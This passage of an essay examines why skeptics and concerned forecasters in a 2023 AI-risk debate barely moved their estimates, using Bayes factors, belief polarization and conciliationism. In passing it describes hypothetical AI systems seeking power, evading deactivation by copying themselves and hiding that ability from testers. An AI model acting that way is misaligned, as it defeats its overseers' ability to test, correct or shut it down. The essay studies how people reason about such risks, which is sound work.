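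A decisive test would vary commitment and publicity separately. The organizers could recruit at least a hundred people from each camp, including many who have published forecasts under their own names, and randomly assign them to four versions of the same two-month debate. In two versions, participants would write down a forecast at the start and another at the end. In the other two, they would give one only at the end. Within each pair, one group would know from the beginning that the organizers planned to publish their final forecasts under their names. The other group would submit final forecasts by a secret ballot that even the organizers couldn't trace.

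Asking only for a final forecast follows one of Li's suggestions, since people who never gave an initial forecast can't look inconsistent with it. The organizers couldn't then see how far each person had moved, but with random assignment they could compare the final gaps between the camps. In 2023 the two camps' medians ended about 200-fold apart in odds. If the gap were still about 200-fold in all four versions, neither written commitment nor publicity would explain much of it. If it were 200-fold with names and 20-fold without them, reputation would explain a good deal.

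The named participants could then vote again in secret. If their secret answers matched those of the people who had never expected publicity, publicity had changed only what they said. If their secret answers differed from that group's as much as their published answers had, publicity had probably changed what they believed.

An experiment can't randomly assign people a twenty-year public record, so the organizers would also need participants without a public record, and would ask some of them to publish a signed article defending their view before the debate. The most famous debaters would be hard to include because there are very few of them, and a secret ballot marked "99%" might reveal who cast it.

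## Whether the reasons arrived and were reasonably discounted

A debate can work properly and still barely change estimates if each side understands the other, correctly judges what it heard to be weak evidence, and updates only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues come close to this explanation of the standstill in 2023. They thought it might not be surprising, since the participants began with different priors and learned little about the future of AI from reading one another's comments.

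### Arguments the hearers already knew

Repeating an argument shouldn't change an estimate that already reflects it, and most of the debaters had heard many of the arguments before they began. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2001. Christiano and Shah worked on alignment professionally. The skeptics of 2023 had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, and as preparation the organizers asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essays on how AI could transform the world. If the essays changed anyone's mind before the first forecast, that change would not appear in the study's before-and-after figures.

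People who did change their views usually did so because of something new to them, such as the supply chain for AI chips or the record of species that died out after humans arrived. This fits the idea that they had already taken the old arguments into account. It fits equally well with the old arguments never having got across, because a fact anyone can look up is also the easiest kind of reason to share.

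A new argument is a better test than a new fact, and one came up in 2023. Flint, a skeptic, thought an AI would have to make a "maximum persistent effort" to wipe out humanity and doubted it would make one. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if wiping out humanity took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint agreed that it would. Pascal then estimated that thirty years of 15% economic growth probably wouldn't give an AI that much power, but thirty years of 30% growth might. Flint had understood the argument and accepted that it was relevant, but could still think such growth very unlikely.

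### Good arguments for false claims

A persuasive case is strong evidence for a claim only if people would have struggled to make one were the claim false, and skilled advocates can often argue persuasively for false claims. Suppose they would find a persuasive case for catastrophe two-thirds as often if no catastrophe were coming as they would if one were. Such a case would then have a Bayes factor of 1.5, so hearing it should raise a listener's odds of catastrophe by only half.

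Scott Alexander described a more extreme version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later reposted with light edits as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world. The book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other fringe authors, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that in this field false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones, so an argument's persuasiveness had a Bayes factor of 1. He decided to ignore it and go along with the archaeology professors.

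Gus, a skeptic in 2023, had reached a similar view of AI. He wrote that he had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. But he had discussed enough such thought experiments at college to distrust them, and he doubted that he and his opponents would "sort it out between us".

Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He evidently doesn't put AI in that category, since he weighed the superforecasters' arguments himself and found them weak. He also thinks the policy has a drawback, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that everyone is wrong about something. And the policy applies only to how convincing an argument sounds. If a hearer can check a step herself, as Ana could check her neighbor's invoices,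 she has evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's skill.

The policy also lets people keep whatever estimate they started with. A concerned researcher at 25% who hears a brilliant argument for calm could cite the policy as readily as a skeptic at 0.1%. It can explain why neither side moved, but it gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

### What a skeptic can expect to learn

Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she already has a reason to change it. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks there is a chance *q* that she will later be at 1% or higher. Then

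*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *q* ≤ 10%

In the 2023 study, participants said how the answers to various questions would change their estimates, but no question resolving by 2030 explained much of the gap between the camps. Rosenberg and colleagues give this limit as one possible reason. The limit is 10% for any tenfold rise. Even if each of the eleven skeptics had independently had that full 10% chance during the project, there would have been a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none would raise their forecast tenfold. So perfectly open-minded skeptics could easily have ended the eight weeks about where they started.

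The concerned participants have much less of an excuse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% can coherently expect a 75% chance of ending up near zero, if she expects to become nearly certain of catastrophe otherwise. The concerned participants could therefore have expected to change their minds a great deal, but they did so only moderately.

The limit also applies only to what a skeptic can expect to find, not to what she might actually find. Someone who thinks a lottery ticket is almost worthless should still believe it has won if its numbers come up. If the concerned group had given the skeptics strong evidence, the skeptics' low initial estimates would not have justified ignoring it.

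### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

Two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly, and end up further apart. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when this can happen. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same Bayes factor, and their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about.

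Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that her builder is good, and her cousin thinks 40%. They find a glowing review online. Both accept that if the site's reviews are genuine, a good builder has an 80% chance of such a review and a bad one 20%. They also accept that if builders write the reviews themselves, the figures are reversed, because bad builders need them more. Ana is 90% sure that the reviews are genuine, and her cousin is 90% sure that they are fake. For Ana, the chance of seeing this review is

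0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the builder is good, and 0.26 if he is bad

Her Bayes factor is about 2.8, so she goes up to 81%. Her cousin's is the inverse, so he goes down to 19%. Neither has made a mistake, so rereading the review won't help, and they need to find out who writes the reviews.

The 2023 forecasts contain a real case. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, one of the questions whose answer would probably widen the gap between the camps. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, gave these estimates of the risk:

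| | Chance of such growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Implied Bayes factor of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 3.5 |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 1/11 |

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and world-ending AI have a lot in common, so rapid growth would be a bad sign. Stella thought it would be a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. She pointed out that the question's fine print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Some of this disagreement might have disappeared if everyone had read the fine print as closely.

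When people hold different background models, the same finding can even reverse which camp is more worried. Ume, a concerned participant at 60%, would have dropped to 3% if testers found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and evade deactivation. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI clever enough to do this would probably hide the ability, so an AI that demonstrated it was more likely to be friendly. Gus, a skeptic, would have gone from 0.5% to 5% on the same finding, ending up more worried than Ume.

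This explains how honest people can fail to converge, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two camps well, because people within each camp also disagreed about how to read the evidence. On the growth question, six people in the concerned group said growth would lower the risk and five said it would raise it. Among the skeptics, two said lower, five said higher and four saw no effect.

### One standard or two

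People can reasonably discount the other side's arguments only if they discount their own side's in the same way. An April 2023 discussion thread that Rosenberg and colleagues published suggests that people often didn't.

Eve, a skeptic, defended an article claiming that real AIs would have bounded goals, such as making a lot of paper clips within a set time and budget, and so would have no reason to take over the world to make one more. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that the article attacked a view that most machine learning researchers who worry about AI don't hold. He linked to two papers, one of which argued that agents with bounded goals could seek power too. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization, the article's term for such limits. Wesley suspected that Eve had just searched for the word. The links in the thread suggest that they were talking about different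 papers.

Dean, another skeptic, dismissed one of the papers as speculation meant to support what its authors already believed, and complained that it offered no evidence of actual behavior. But he was confident, also without evidence, that a general AI trained on human data would pick up human values. Wesley also had a double standard. He told Blake on a call that comparisons with past events were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, but in the thread he used one himself, citing what happened to other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

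A small bias of this kind can matter a lot if it affects every argument. Suppose the concerned side has five independent arguments that each deserve a Bayes factor of 3. Together they multiply the odds by 243, which takes a skeptic from 0.1% to about 20%. If she gives each one a factor of 1.5 instead, they multiply her odds by only 7.6, and she ends at about 0.8%. Each discount looks modest, but together they account for nearly the whole gap between the camps. Real arguments about AI share many premises, so the true effect would be smaller. A concerned participant could make the same error by slightly underrating five skeptical arguments.

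### Why not meet in the middle?

Some philosophers think that when capable, informed people keep disagreeing, the disagreement itself is a reason for them to move their estimates closer together. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers. This view, called conciliationism, doesn't require either friend to see the other's working.

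In the 2023 debate, the skeptics' final median estimate was 0.12% and the other camp's was 20%. The midpoint is about 10% if one averages the percentages, or about 1.7% if one averages the log odds. To reach either midpoint, the skeptics would have had to raise their estimates more than tenfold.

The skeptics' low estimates left little room for the possibility that their opponents were right. If a skeptic thinks there is even a 0.6% chance that 20% is the correct estimate, that alone contributes 0.12% to her own. So the median skeptic had to be at least 99.4% sure that the concerned group's figure was wrong. Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, had to be far surer. By contrast, a concerned participant can give the skeptics' view a 50% chance of being right and stay at 20% by putting the risk at about 40% if they are wrong.

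The usual reply is that the other side isn't equally competent on this question. Adam Elga defends a form of conciliationism in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), but he accepts this kind of reply for messy disputes such as abortion. People who disagree about abortion tend to disagree about many related matters too, so neither side regards the other as equally likely to be right. The camps of 2023 were in much the same position. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and most skeptics wouldn't have changed their estimates if well-known alignment researchers had become less worried. Each camp distrusted the other's judgment about AI risk in particular, but seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

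The reply is weak if the only evidence of the other side's incompetence is its disagreement. Each camp would need independent grounds, and neither had good ones. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament, and Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. A skeptic could point to past alarms, such as Y2K, that worried many informed people and came to little. But to justify 99.4% confidence, she would need a long list of them and very few cases in which the worriers were right. The conciliationists therefore have a good case against the most extreme estimates, even if they can't say what estimate the two camps should settle on.

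### Telling discounting from failed transmission

Both explanations fit the nearly unchanged medians and the larger shift among newcomers at Harvard. Looking at what people could do with an argument that hadn't changed their minds is more useful.

Someone who has understood an argument and found it weak should be able to restate it, identify the step she doubts, and say what would change her mind. The skeptics of 2023 could mostly do this. When asked for the concerned group's best arguments, Blake included a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Many skeptics named a finding that would raise their estimates, and in 2021 Christiano identified the step he rejected in the cheetah analogy. These cases suggest that people discounted the arguments reasonably, although nobody tested whether the skeptics could apply the concerned view to new examples.

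In other cases, the argument seems not to have gotten across, so the other person could not have weighed it correctly. Hanson wrote in 2008 that he had yet to comprehend Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzee brains, and Eve and Wesley seem to have argued about a paper without agreeing on which one it was.

Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Ngo sensibly gave limited weight to a claim that Yudkowsky couldn't explain, and if Yudkowsky did have a good reason for it, Ngo never received it.
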